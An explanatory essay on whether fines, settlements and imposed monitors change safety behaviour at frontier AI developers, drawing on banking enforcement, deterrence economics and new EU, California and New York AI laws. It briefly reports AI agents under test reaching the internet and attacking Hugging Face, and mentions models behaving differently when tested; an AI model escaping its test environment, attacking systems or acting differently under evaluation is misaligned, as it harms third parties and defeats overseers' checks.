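# Do large fines and imposed monitors change safety behaviour at AI developers?

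## Fines, settlements and monitors, and the rules AI developers now face

Corporate enforcement is what governments do when a company itself, not just an employee, breaks the law. Authorities cannot imprison a company, so they fine it, order it to fix the controls that failed, and sometimes appoint an outsider to check the fixes. American regulators and prosecutors developed much of this practice in cases about bribery, fraud and money laundering. European authorities rely more on fines.

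In 2026, governments gained new powers to penalise frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union can now fine them a share of their worldwide revenue, California can sue them for departing from their own safety plans, and New York will be able to do the same from January 2027. Nobody knows yet whether this will change their safety behaviour, meaning what a developer does to reduce serious harm (testing, security, delayed releases, reporting) rather than what its documents promise. Most of the evidence comes from older industries, above all banking.

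### How a corporate case ends

Few cases against large companies reach trial. The company and the authority usually negotiate a deal, and its form depends mainly on whether the authority is a regulator or a criminal prosecutor.

A regulator's basic tool is the civil money penalty, a fine that a regulator or civil court imposes without a criminal conviction. Legislators usually set a maximum, and how violations are counted matters as much as the amount. American bank regulators count by the day. For the most serious knowing violations, the maximum for a bank is $1 million or 1% of its total assets, whichever is less, for each day the violation lasts, before adjustment for inflation. For a violation lasting three years at a large bank, the maximum would exceed $1 billion.

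A penalty often comes with a consent order, which is a binding order that a company accepts to end the regulator's case. The order usually lists required fixes, and the company usually accepts it without admitting or denying the findings. A bank might have to hire a qualified compliance chief, re-examine several years of transactions and submit a plan within 90 days. The regulator lifts the order only when it is satisfied, which can take many years, and breaking the order is itself a violation. A few orders add a growth restriction, which stops the company from expanding until it fixes the problem.

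Prosecutors can also use a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), under which they file charges in court but hold them, commonly for about three years, while the company pays a penalty, cooperates and improves its controls. They drop the charges if the company keeps its promises. Otherwise they can go ahead with the prosecution, and by then the company has usually signed a statement admitting the facts. In the United States, prosecutors normally decide whether the company has broken the agreement, and judges have little say. In England, a judge must find the agreement fair and in the interests of justice before it takes effect. Under a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors make similar demands but file no charges in court.

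The harshest negotiated outcome is a guilty plea, in which the company accepts a conviction and a judge sentences it, sometimes to probation. A convicted company can lose its licences or its government contracts, and prosecutors remember the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed around the time of its 2002 conviction. The Supreme Court overturned that conviction in 2005.

One scandal often ends in several of these at once. For example, a parent company may sign a DPA while a subsidiary pleads guilty and two or three regulators announce consent orders and penalties on the same day. The headline figure is therefore often a sum of payments to different authorities, some of which may credit what the company pays the others.

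### Monitors and examiners

A monitor is an outside person or firm that checks whether a company is keeping to a settlement and reports on what it finds. Many are former prosecutors who work with a team of lawyers and accountants. In US Justice Department cases, the company typically proposes a few candidates and the department picks one or asks for more names. In other cases, a regulator or a judge chooses. The company pays the monitor, but the monitor is neither its employee nor its lawyer.

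The settlement determines what the monitor has access to, usually the company's documents, computer systems and staff, except for legally privileged material. The monitor draws up a work plan, reviews the company's controls, writes a report with recommendations, and later checks what the company did about them. The company must adopt each recommendation or propose an alternative that serves the same purpose, and the prosecutor or regulator settles any dispute. Reports go to that authority and normally to the company, but are rarely made public. A monitor cannot impose fines, so its influence depends on what the prosecutor or regulator is willing to do after reading the report.

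From inside a bank, an examiner's work looks similar to a monitor's, but examiners are government employees with a standing legal right to inspect, even without a prior violation. At the largest American banks, teams of examiners follow the business all year. They examine the whole bank, while a monitor covers one settlement, and they do not leave after three years. The bank has no part in choosing them, and if they find a serious fault, their agency can issue an order or a fine.

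Some proposals for AI would create resident evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Their role could be closer to a monitor's or an examiner's, depending on who appoints them and what happens to their findings.

### Why money-laundering cases are a useful comparison

An anti-money-laundering (AML) programme is the set of controls a bank must run to spot and report criminal money. The bank checks who its customers are, uses software to flag unusual transactions, has staff investigate the alerts, and reports the suspicious ones to the government. It must also name a responsible officer, train its staff and commission independent tests. Regulators can punish a bank for failing to run an adequate programme without proving that a particular crime went through it. The harm from a weak programme falls largely on outsiders, such as victims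 of fraud and of the drug trade, while the bank saves the cost of the controls and keeps the customers. An AI developer is in a similar position with its safety programme, because it pays for testing and accepts delays while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. However, bank regulators have had decades to work out what an adequate programme contains, and a bank guards against criminals who use its services, whereas an AI developer must also guard against the behaviour of its own product.

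### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. All of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risk", must also address dangers such as loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical or biological incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

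The fine is capped at 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap once revenue passes €500 million. Because the cap is based on the previous year's revenue, a developer whose revenue triples in a year faces a cap of about 1% of its current revenue.

The Commission may impose the fine on four grounds, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, and must show intent or negligence in each case:

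- the provider broke the Act's rules for its models
- it failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- it failed to carry out a measure the Commission had requested
- it refused access to a model that the Commission wanted to evaluate

Only the first of these concerns the safety duties themselves. The rest concern obstructing the regulator, which the Commission can fine without proving that the model was dangerous. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is enough for a fine, wherever the company has its headquarters.

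*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules dated 20 July, lets the European Commission ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including access to source code and the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company does not learn which tests they ran. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and in judging their independence it must consider shared ownership, shared staff and any contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an expert but, unlike a company negotiating over a monitor with US federal authorities, it does not draw up the list of candidates.

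The same rules let the Commission act before it opens a case. If it sees a prima facie breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. For a company that depends on releasing new models, a few months of such a ban might well do more harm than the fine.

A fine takes longer. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time that court proceedings take. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also make a provider's commitments binding, roughly as a consent order does, and reopen a closed case if the provider breaks them.

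The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents recipients of the requests, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the supervisory approach had been "very cooperative" before August, but that the office now expected companies to have their documentation ready. It also put additional questions to providers of systemic-risk models. The office may not have enough staff to review the answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

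### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, works mainly through disclosure. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and publish a transparency report with each new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

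Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety thresholds and breaks the law by departing from them. The state does not set how safe a model has to be, so a developer that follows a weak framework may be in full compliance. Under anti-money-laundering rules, by contrast, an examiner can find a bank's programme inadequate even if the bank followed it fully.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The section has no rule for counting violations, so a court may have to decide whether a report that stays missing for six months is one violation or many.

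The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the concessions lawmakers made to the bill's opponents. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

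New York also lowered the fines in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that brought it close to California's law. Under the final terms, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The earlier figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

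Only New York raises the stated cap on fines for repeat violations, and the wording of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does not require the later violation to be of the same kind as the first. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The Act also creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and has put monitors into several of them. The office can write further reporting rules, and large developers will fund it through a levy, much as banks pay for their examiners. The office's own fines are only $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct a false one.

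| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who pursues it | European Commission | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
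| Power to test models | Yes | No | No |
| Fines by 5 December 2026 | None public | None public | Not yet in force |

Against the revenue of the largest developers the American sums are very small. None of these laws provides expressly for a monitor.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

No fine under any of the three laws had become public by 5 December 2026. New York cannot impose one yet, and the European Commission has had the power to fine for only four months. California provides more evidence, because SB 53 has been in force for most of a year and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, has twice accused OpenAI of violating it. The first accusation, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI rejected it (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). In September the group argued that OpenAI had released newer models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing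 (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's general unfair-competition statute and its public-nuisance law, not SB 53. The unfair-competition statute caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, though a prosecutor can count many violations.

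One plausible reason for the choice is that an attack on computer systems in which nobody was hurt does not fit easily into SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta's lawyers do allege that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which comes close to SB 53's ban on departing from a published framework, so the newer law could still become part of the case. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover for failing to answer its regulator's questions, but SB 53 has no equivalent penalty.

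## Two views of fines: a deterrent or a price

The new AI laws rely mainly on fines, and scholars disagree about how fines affect companies. Many economists regard them as a deterrent, reasoning that a company will obey the law if it expects the penalty to cost more than it would gain from the violation. Critics answer that a company may treat a fine as the price of breaking the law, and that the people who decide to break it seldom pay the fine themselves.

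### The condition for deterrence

Jeremy Bentham set out the deterrence view in 1789, and the economist Gary Becker (1968) revived it by analysing crime as economists analyse any other choice. Becker assumed that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring in another activity. On this account, offenders have the same kinds of motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

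For a company that is considering an illegal shortcut, the condition for deterrence is:

p × F ≥ G

In this condition, p is the chance that authorities find and punish the violation, F is the fine, and G is the company's gain from the shortcut. If p × F is smaller than G, the shortcut is profitable on average, even if the fine is large. This assumes that the company cares only about averages, and a company that dislikes risk would hold back at a somewhat lower fine.

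The standard rule, given in Polinsky and Shavell's survey *law, public enforcement of* (2008), sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a violation does $100 million of harm and authorities catch half of all such violations, the fine should be $200 million. On average, the company then pays for the harm it does, so it goes ahead only when its gain is larger than that harm. The rule deliberately leaves those violations undeterred. When the harm exceeds the gain, as one would expect of a serious safety failure, the fine also meets the condition for deterrence.

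Becker thought that fines set at the right level would make most other remedies unnecessary. He argued that in antitrust cases, it would be pointless to break up companies or order them to stop, because companies that expected to pay more than they gained would stop on their own. On this reasoning, a regulator that sets its fines correctly needs neither consent orders nor monitors.

The theory also favours large, rare fines. Collecting a fine costs the state little, while detection takes inspectors and investigators, so a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons to set fines below the maximum, one of which is that an offender who already faces the highest possible fine has no reason to avoid doing something worse. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed that the probability of conviction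 matters more than the size of the punishment. A company responds to the probability it perceives, which is largely a guess under a law that has not yet produced a fine.

Enforcers also threaten higher fines for repeat offences. Polinsky and Shavell find this useful only where ordinary penalties deter too little, because the threat of a higher second fine then also raises the cost of a first violation. In August 2026, for example, the American brokerage UBS Financial Services agreed to pay $125 million to three other bodies and FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces money-laundering rules. This was more than eight times the firm's 2018 penalty of $14.5 million. FinCEN found that the firm had failed to fix the weaknesses behind the first case and had developed new ones. It warned that "recidivist financial institutions will face severe repercussions", according to the law firm Willkie's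 *FinCEN Sets the Bar Higher, Again* (2026). The increase could have deterred the brokerage only if its managers had expected it in 2018, though it may still influence other firms.

### A worked example

Suppose a company gains $300 million by skipping safety work, and authorities catch one violation in five. To cancel out that gain on average, the fine must be at least $1.5 billion, because one fifth of $1.5 billion is $300 million.

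This assumes that the company pays at once, but investigations and appeals take years, and managers value money due later less than money due now. If they discount the future at 10% a year, a dollar due in seven years is worth 51 cents to them today. To have the same effect, the fine must be 1.95 times as large (1.1 to the seventh power), or about $2.9 billion. *No Soul to Damn*, by the law professor John Coffee (1981), makes the same point about fines paid in instalments, which are much smaller in effect because payment is deferred.

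Most companies also settle for less than the full amount. If r is the yearly discount rate, t the delay in years and s the share of the fine that the authority gives up in a settlement, the condition becomes:

F ≥ G × (1 + r)^t ÷ (p × (1 − s))

| Situation | Full fine needed to deter a $300 million gain |
|---|---|
| Certain detection, immediate payment | $300 million |
| Detection one time in five | $1.5 billion |
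| The same, paid after seven years | $2.9 billion |
| The same, with a 30% settlement discount | $4.2 billion |
| The same, with a 50% settlement discount | $5.8 billion |

If the full fine stayed at $2.9 billion and the company could count on a 30% discount, the violation would cost it an average of $210 million in today's money, leaving it $90 million ahead. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that settlements dilute deterrence, because a company settles only if doing so lowers the burden it expects. They suggest that the state may be able to compensate by raising the penalty.

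But a settlement may also make a company pay sooner. At a 10% discount rate, a company that gets 30% off but pays four years earlier saves roughly nothing. Reducing fines for companies that report themselves need not weaken deterrence either. In the example, a company that expects to pay $300 million on average would confess if the fine for doing so were slightly lower, and the shortcut would still earn it almost nothing.

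### When a fine becomes a price

Becker regarded any punishment as a price, whether a fine or six months in jail for stealing a car. Critics worry that a price can replace a sense of obligation, so that people who once felt they should obey now feel entitled to break the rule if they pay.

Their best-known evidence comes from day-care centres. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, and the other four were the control group. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without explaining why.

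Those six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each before the fine, about 16 while it was in force and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. In the control group the average fell from 10 to about 8. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, so the deterrence condition can explain why so small a fine failed to stop the lateness, but not why lateness doubled.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Parents may have felt bad about imposing on a teacher's kindness and stopped feeling bad once they were paying for a service. Or they may have learned from the fine that the worst consequence of being late was 10 shekels, which they still knew after it ended. Before the fine, some may have feared losing their child's place, because the contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late.

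The second explanation applies more easily to companies, because it does not require a company to feel guilt. If the European Commission's first fine on an AI developer were small, other developers could reasonably conclude that a violation costs less than they had feared.

Follow-up studies disagree about this result. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks. Lateness again rose under the fine and did not fall afterwards, and it rose most among the families who had already been late most often. But when Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to people in an online survey, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, respondents expected to be late less with the fine. The survey also found no sign of the shift in moral attitudes. Survey predictions are weaker evidence than the actual behaviour of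 parents in Haifa.

The parents' situation differed importantly from a company's because they were certain to be caught, they paid out of their own pockets, and the fine was tiny. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have worked. Their experiment is a reason to be wary of small fines, but it does not show that a $2.9 billion fine would encourage violations.

### Shareholders pay, managers decide

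Even a large fine may not affect the people whose decisions it is meant to change. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London security think tank, called the UBS penalty "a rounding error" next to the bank's earnings, according to Starling Insights' *Are AML Fines a "Rounding Error" for Banks?* (2026). He also favours more personal accountability, since managers can benefit from taking risks while their institution pays the eventual cost.

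Coffee argued in 1981 that a fine can deter a company without deterring its managers. Suppose there is a 40% chance that authorities will catch a violation. That may be too risky for the company, but a middle manager who misses a profit target by obeying the law may face a 50% chance of dismissal. The violation is then safer for the manager, because the fine would fall on the company and affect the manager only indirectly. Coffee thought that most corporate crime started at this level, under pressure from a head office that set targets and did not ask how its divisions met them. Loyalty could also lead to violations, for instance when engineers devoted to a project suppressed bad safety findings.

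Economists reply that a company that expects to pay for the harm its employees cause has good reason to supervise them, and can use pay, promotion and dismissal to align their interests with its own. Coffee doubted that this works well in practice, because employees can hide misconduct from their employer as well as from the government. A company that expects only a modest fine also has little reason to look for misconduct. Both arguments seem right, and which matters more probably depends on the company. Coffee was thinking of large industrial firms with many semi-independent divisions. At an AI developer, top executives may decide on a major release themselves, and at some companies they own enough shares for a large fine to hurt them financially.

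A heavy fine can harm people other than shareholders by reducing the value of a company's bonds, leading to job losses and raising prices for customers. Coffee called this the overspill problem and believed that it made judges lenient. In the American price-fixing case over electrical equipment, which ended in 1961, the average corporate fine was $16,550, and General Electric, which paid the most, lost well under 1% of that year's profit. The point about leniency is now dated, since by 2026 FinCEN alone had penalised the cryptocurrency exchange Binance $3.4 billion and TD Bank $1.3 billion. Such fines can still harm people other than shareholders, and whether they change what companies do is a separate question.

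### The deterrence trap

Even if managers did act purely in the company's interest, a fine could fail to deter them, because no authority can collect more than the company has. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. In his example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of being caught is 8%, the fine must be $12.5 million to deter the crime, which is more than the company can pay. Threatening a $50 million fine would deter it no more, since either amount would bankrupt it. Once the chance of being caught falls below 10%, no fine can deter this company from the crime.

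The trap depends on how often violations stay hidden. Coffee noted that price-fixing tends to come out because it involves several companies and many employees. Safety violations can stay inside one firm, and customers often don't know that a product they use is unsafe. A safety test skipped by an AI developer would be similarly hard to detect. If one in fifty violations were detected, deterring the $300 million shortcut would require a fine of $15 billion, even if it were paid immediately.

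The size of the possible harm from AI creates a second version of the problem. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in the magazine Noema that a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer whatever the courts awarded. Once the possible harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

### Larger fines and their limits

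Raising fines in line with company size is the obvious answer to both the price problem and the trap. Becker opposed this because he thought a fine should reflect the harm done, regardless of the offender's income. Bentham had argued that a fixed sum is deeply unequal and that a fine should take a set share of the offender's fortune. The EU's AI Act, which caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, is closer to Bentham's view.

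Capping fines at a percentage of revenue keeps the legal maximum from becoming trivial as a company grows, but revenue measures neither the harm nor the gain. A developer with modest revenue might skip safety work to release a model first and use the release to raise money. Its gain would be large, but its maximum fine would be small. Under a 3% cap, the $2.9 billion fine in the example is possible only for a company with revenue of at least about $97 billion a year.

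Very large penalties can also punish the innocent. In Coffee's example, a company that faces a $30 million claim and believes the plaintiff has a 10% chance of winning would rationally settle for $2.5 million even if it had done nothing wrong. A company facing a ruinous fine can also warn politicians and unions about layoffs, and they may press the authority to back down.

Some alternatives avoid the trap without a larger cash fine. Coffee suggested an "equity fine", which a company would pay in newly issued shares, so that the penalty could draw on future earnings and leave cash for wages. Authorities can also raise the probability of detection. If they caught four violations in five, a fine of $375 million would deter the $300 million shortcut. They can also penalise a dangerous act before it causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of storing chemicals in a substandard tank.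 A fine for using the tank can be far smaller than a fine for a spill and deter equally well, because most such tanks never leak. However, the authority must then estimate how dangerous the act was, which is hard when the act involves an AI model.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's own proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, uses private lawsuits instead of regulators. In American tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, a court can sometimes add punitive damages on top of the compensation. Weil would use them to make a developer pay for a catastrophe that it risked but did not cause. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have gone much worse, the jury would estimate the larger risk and include it in the award.

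In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 100 deaths from the first risk and 8,000 from the second. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US regulators use, this comes to $81 billion. Weil would spread that sum over all the cases in which victims can realistically collect compensation.

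The main attraction is that the government does not need to know how to make an AI system safe. The developer, which knows more, has to work that out or bear the cost. Juries would make mistakes, but Weil argues that rough estimates are good enough if they are not consistently too high or too low, because the developer responds to the average award it expects.

Weil acknowledges that punitive damages could lead a developer to prevent the small, embarrassing accidents that bring lawsuits while doing little about the catastrophic risk. The public would then lose the warnings those accidents provide. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the accident would also have reduced the larger risk. Lawyers would presumably argue over this limit in every case.

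The deterrence trap is also a problem here. Weil estimates that insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, so the scheme works best if near misses are common enough to divide the $81 billion into sums that a developer can pay. If only one happened before the catastrophe, a single award would have to cover the whole amount. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026).

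American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensatory damages. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, while Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would give it the main role. Either way, the company or its insurer would pay, so a manager who fears dismissal more than a lawsuit would still have a reason to take shortcuts on safety.

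## The arguments over monitors, limits on the business and personal liability

A fine leaves a company to decide what to fix. Authorities that doubt it will act can impose a monitor, restrict its business until it fixes the problems, or take legal action against the people in charge. Lawyers and economists disagree about all three measures, and the US Justice Department reversed its position on monitors in 2021 and again in 2025.

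### Reform from inside

*Structural Reform Prosecution* (Garrett, 2007) describes how US federal prosecutors, after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, pursued far more companies and offered them leniency in exchange for internal reform. Prosecutors had seldom charged whole organisations before, because a conviction could ruin a company and hurt its employees and the public. In 2005, for example, the accounting firm KPMG avoided a trial over tax shelters by closing its entire private tax practice, helping prosecutors investigate former employees, and accepting a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, as its monitor for three years. A fine might have cost KPMG as much money, but the firm could have kept the tax practice.

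Garrett thought the alternatives were worse. Fines large enough to deter would severely harm bystanders, and prosecuting only individuals would ignore Congress, which had told prosecutors to pursue organisations too.

The other main argument for monitors is that they detect misconduct. *Follow-up Enforcement* (Jennings, 2021) argues that enforcers lose interest in a company once they have settled with it, because new cases do more for their reputations than policing old ones. Jennings cites an estimate that only one in three frauds at American public companies comes to light. A monitor raises the chance of detection at the company it watches, so a smaller fine is enough to deter that company.

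Dan Ray, a forensic accountant and former FBI agent who has twice served as a monitor, described the work to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, in 2014. He interviewed people from the chairman down to junior sales staff and toured plants in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America. In both jobs he came across transactions that raised new concerns. He asked the company what it was going to do about them rather than investigating them himself. He thought the companies cooperated because they could still face a criminal trial.

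### When prosecutors should impose reform

Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, support imposed reform only in narrow circumstances. They think prosecutors can usually rely on penalties alone, if a company pays more when it had weak controls, hid the crime or refused to cooperate. Such penalties give a company its own reasons to police its staff.

A fine can fail to change a company's behaviour if the company cannot pay it, which Coffee calls the deterrence trap, or if the company needs more specific duties than a general penalty sets. Arlen and Kahan would handle both problems by changing the penalties or writing regulations in advance. They would let prosecutors impose reforms only where top managers personally gain from tolerating misconduct or from weak policing, which they call "policing agency costs". Raising the company's fine does little good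 in those cases, because the managers who would have to respond are the ones who benefit from leaving things alone.

Arlen and Kahan argue that imposed reforms must either place precise duties on named people who expect to answer for a breach, or move responsibility to people who do not share the managers' interest, such as outside directors or a monitor. They see little need for either when a controlling shareholder can make managers act in the company's interest, when managers investigated and reported the crime promptly, or when the company has since changed hands. They therefore reject the department's practice of encouraging imposed reforms wherever a company had a deficient compliance programme.

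By this test, a frontier AI developer whose founder holds a controlling stake would usually be a poor candidate for a monitor. If it skips safety tests because that is more profitable, the penalty is too small or too unlikely. If the possible harm exceeds the company's total assets, no penalty is large enough, and Arlen and Kahan favour regulation in advance. A law that placed resident evaluators in every large developer would fit their reasoning better than a monitor appointed after an accident.

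### What critics say about monitors

Monitors are expensive. The commodities trader Glencore paid $142 million for two of them in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025). Critics say companies could spend such sums better on their own controls. The cost has some deterrent value, since a company that fears a monitor has one more reason to obey the law, but Justice Department policy forbids prosecutors from imposing a monitor as a punishment.

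Companies also complain that monitors stray beyond their mandate. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired to fix e-book prices and appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to review its antitrust compliance. Three months after he started, Apple's lawyers asked the judge to remove him, saying he was trying to expand his mandate and demanding too much money. Bromwich reported that Apple was limiting his access to staff and documents, and the judge accused Apple of "doing its best to slow down the process". Outsiders could follow the dispute only because Bromwich filed partly redacted reports in open court, which is unusual.

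Prosecutors have also overreached. Garrett describes a settlement in which they made the New York Racing Association install slot machines because state officials wanted the revenue for schools. In another, a pharmaceutical company had to pay $5 million for a chair in business ethics at the law school that the prosecutor, Chris Christie, had attended.

Garrett told the Daily Journal that prosecutors choose monitors "from among their own". Christie chose a former boss, the former Attorney General John Ashcroft, to monitor a medical device maker for a fee of up to $52 million, and the scandal led the Justice Department to issue selection rules in 2008. The practice continued under those rules. When Volkswagen had to take a monitor in 2017 for cheating on emissions tests, the job went to Larry Thompson, the former Deputy Attorney General whose 2003 memo had set out the department's policy on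 prosecuting companies. Monitors can hire engineers, but the person who decides what to look for and what to report has usually been a lawyer. Legal training is much better suited to a bribery case than to finding out whether a vehicle, or an AI model, behaves differently when someone is testing it.

The strongest complaint about monitors is that their reports are secret, which prevents anyone from settling the other complaints. The insurer AIG had a monitor from 2005, James Cole, whose first assignment was to review certain transactions at its financial products unit. Losses at that unit nearly bankrupted AIG in 2008, and the government committed $182.5 billion to rescue it. Cole's task may have been too narrow to cover the danger. A journalist sued for his reports, and in 2013 an appeals court ruled that they were neither judicial nor public records. In 2009 the Government Accountability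 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had lost twelve reports from seven monitors.

The company pays its monitor, and usually negotiates the fee and says which candidate it prefers. Ray showed companies drafts of his reports so that they could correct errors. He said he never felt pressed to soften his advice, but that it was a "fine line". Department rules bar a company from employing its monitor for at least two years afterwards, which removes the most direct incentive to be lenient. But a monitor who hopes for similar work elsewhere still has a reason to avoid becoming known as difficult.

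### Justice Department policy from 2021 to 2026

Prosecutors included monitors in 40% of their deferred and non-prosecution agreements in 2008, but in only about a quarter over the next several years. Guidance issued in 2018, during the first Trump administration, treated monitors as unnecessary in many cases. In October 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco withdrew any guidance suggesting that monitors were disfavoured or exceptional. She told prosecutors they could require a monitor whenever they needed one to be confident that a company was keeping its promises.

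Practice changed less than the announcement suggested. In *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, Polite (2023) described the new rules as much the same in substance as the 2018 version. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Monitorships* (2025) lists the monitors in cases handled by its Fraud Section, which covers foreign bribery and large corporate frauds. It shows ten appointed in 2016, five in 2022, and none in 2023 or 2024. Other parts of the department required monitors at Binance and TD Bank in those two years. But several trading firms that settled bribery cases in that period only had to send prosecutors their own progress reports, as Radical Compliance's *DOJ Monitorship Policy Disappears* points out.

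In spring 2025 the department paused existing monitorships and reviewed them. On 12 May Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, then the head of the Criminal Division, gave prosecutors four things to consider before imposing a new one:

- the risk that the crime will recur in a way that significantly affects US interests
- whether another regulator can provide enough oversight
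- how well the company's compliance programme works at the time of the settlement
- whether the company can test and update its own controls

Monitors must now work under a cap on hourly rates and a budget that the department approves in advance, and must meet the company and prosecutors together at least twice a year. Galeotti argued that monitors add less than they seem to, because company leaders must already personally certify, under penalty of law, that their compliance programme is effective. In a speech that month, *Head of the Criminal Division, Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, he told bankers to expect fewer monitors because their value was "often outweighed by the costs they impose".

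The case for monitors could be stronger at AI developers than at banks, because examiners have a standing right to inspect a bank and no federal agency has a comparable right at a frontier AI developer.

The department ended few monitorships early, but few existed. By September 2025 it had released Glencore, the British bank NatWest and the shipbuilder Austal USA from their monitors, according to PYMNTS's *Binance and Justice Department in Talks to End Oversight Requirement*, which cites Bloomberg. Austal's monitors had started only that year, while NatWest's was due to finish within months anyway. Guidepost Solutions' *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships* also lists the waste company Stericycle. That case is less clear. According to Willkie (2025), Stericycle's monitor had a term of only two years, followed by self-reporting, so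 the department may have cut short the self-reporting rather than the monitorship.

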